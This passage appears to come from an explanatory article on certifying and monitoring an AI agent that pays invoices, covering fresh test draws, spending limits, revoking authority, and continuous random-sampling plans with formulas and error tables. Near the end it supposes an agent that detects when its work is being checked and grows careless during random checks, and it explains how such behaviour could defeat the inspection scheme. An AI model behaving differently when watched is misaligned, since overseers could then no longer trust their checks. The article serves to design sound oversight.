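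The auditor can draw the next 300 invoices from the 11,610 that haven't appeared in any test. Because all the earlier draws were random, the remaining invoices still represent the full list. If the auditor had removed only the invoices that the agent failed, the list would have become easier with every attempt. Once the company has figures for a newer quarter, it should draw from those instead.

The hard tests are more difficult to replace. The auditor retires any test whose details the developers have seen and creates a new one from the same rule or template. Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that rotating the cases doesn't by itself keep a test set independent once its results have guided revisions. Developers can learn which part to work on even from a simple "failed". A later pass can show that the agent now follows a rule, but the company shouldn't take a rising score on these parts to mean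 that the agent has improved generally. New tests may also be easier than the ones they replace, which the auditor can check by running an older version of the agent on both.

Suppose the developers fix the agent's handling of incomplete records. On the second attempt, it fails on five of 300 fresh invoices, passes the hard parts and has no severe failures, so the company promotes it.

### What the promotion permits

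Before the first attempt, the company decided that for the first three months a promoted agent could pay invoices without review only if they were under €1,000. This limits the damage from each mistake, but the agent might do worse on these small invoices than on the full population. Suppose 210 of the 300 invoices are under €1,000, and the agent fails on four of them. The lower limit for small invoices is then about 95.7%, which still meets the standard. The agent must pass both this check and the overall one, so adding this check can't increase the risk of a false promotion.

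Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy, because a person who reviews an agent's work can catch its mistakes before they take effect. A later promotion to €10,000 should therefore require new evidence instead of following automatically after three months without incident.

The promotion applies only to the version the company tested. In the framework of *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, an agent doesn't automatically keep its authority after learning something that changes how it works. It can also lose authority when only its surroundings change. In one of the paper's examples, a trading agent tested in calm markets has its limits reduced when prices become volatile. For the invoice agent, the equivalent might be a new accounts system or a takeover that brings in hundreds of unfamiliar suppliers.

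Withdrawing permission must also stop payments that are already waiting. In another of the paper's examples, an agent queues an order and then loses some of its authority before the order goes out. A system that checks permission only when the order enters the queue would still execute it. The payment system should therefore check the agent's permissions again immediately before sending money.

### Random checks and demotion

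After the promotion, the clerk still checks some of the agent's work, and how the invoices are chosen still matters. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that AI monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 records of AI agents' work a week, of which people review about 50. As with the AI judges of clinical notes, only random checks can show how many problems the monitors miss.

Factories have used such checks since the 1940s. *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes* (Hryniewicz, 2011) describes a plan by the statistician Harold Dodge that suits the invoice agent.

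1. The clerk checks every invoice until $i$ in a row are right.
2. The clerk then checks each invoice with probability $f$.
3. As soon as a random check finds an error, the clerk goes back to checking everything.

If errors occur independently at a constant rate $p$, and the clerk catches and corrects every error in the checked invoices, the long-run share of invoices checked is

$$F = \frac{f}{f+(1-f)(1-p)^i}$$

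Suppose the company chooses $i = 100$ and $f = 1/20$.

| Agent's error rate | Share of invoices checked | Uncaught errors per 1,000 invoices |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 8.7 |
| 2% | 28% | 14.3 |
| 3% | 53% | 14.2 |
| 5% | 90% | 5.1 |

A less reliable agent gets more checks, so uncaught errors never exceed about 15 per 1,000 in the long run. If the error rate rises suddenly, an average of 19 errors will go unchecked before a random check finds one, because each error has a one-in-20 chance of being checked. Those errors would cost less than €19,000 on average if each invoice is under €1,000, but could cost ten times as much at the full limit of €10,000.

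One drawback of the plan is that a single error restores full checking, which would happen about once every 1,300 invoices for an agent with a 2% error rate. Hryniewicz describes a gentler version in which the clerk resumes full checking only if a second error turns up soon after the first. If "soon" means within the next 100 random checks, the share of this agent's invoices that are checked falls from 28% to about 18%, but uncaught errors rise from 14.3 to 16.5 per 1,000. The company could use this version for small mistakes and still end the promotion immediately after a severe failure.

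Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the original plan still limits uncaught errors when the error rate varies, but the limit is much weaker. It is

$$\frac{1/f-1}{i+1/f} = \frac{19}{120} \approx 15.8\%$$

This worst case occurs only if the process makes no errors while the clerk checks every invoice, then gets every invoice wrong during random checks. Hryniewicz compares such a process to an "evil demon" trying to outsmart the inspector, and says that critics consider it hardly realistic. It is less far-fetched for an AI agent that can tell when someone is checking its work, although such an agent would probably become only somewhat careless during random checks. The company should therefore hide whether full checking is in force, as well as which invoices the clerk checks.

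Full checking could also last a long time if the agent has become much worse. *Standard Practice for Single- and Multi-Level Continuous Sampling*, an industrial standard, sets rules for when checkers must act on this. The invoice company could end the promotion if the clerk checks 1,500 invoices without finding 100 correct ones in a row. An agent with a 2% error rate would reach this limit in fewer than one in 100 periods of full checking, and one with a 5% error rate in about 65 of 100.

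In Weber and Taneja's system, demotion is automatic when quality falls, but a new promotion requires fresh evidence and a person's approval. The invoice company could follow the same principle. The clerk could restore full checking without asking anyone, but an agent that has lost its promotion would have to pass a new benchmark.

The company shouldn't use error rates from live checks to choose between two versions that worked in different months. *CARE* (2026), a system for improving customer-service agents, uses its live error rate only for monitoring because the traffic keeps changing, and compares versions on a fixed set of cases. If the company wants to replace the promoted agent with a newer version, it should run both on the same random invoices.

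The invoice company should repeat the 300-invoice test at regular intervals, not only when an update looks risky, even if every small update has passed its own test. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) describes a system that accepts a change only after replaying earlier cases. It rejected 383 changes, 55% of which had improved the failure that prompted them but made other cases worse. An agent could still get worse after accepting only changes that had passed individually, because the test looked for drops of at least five points on single cases, and the harm came from smaller losses spread over many tasks.
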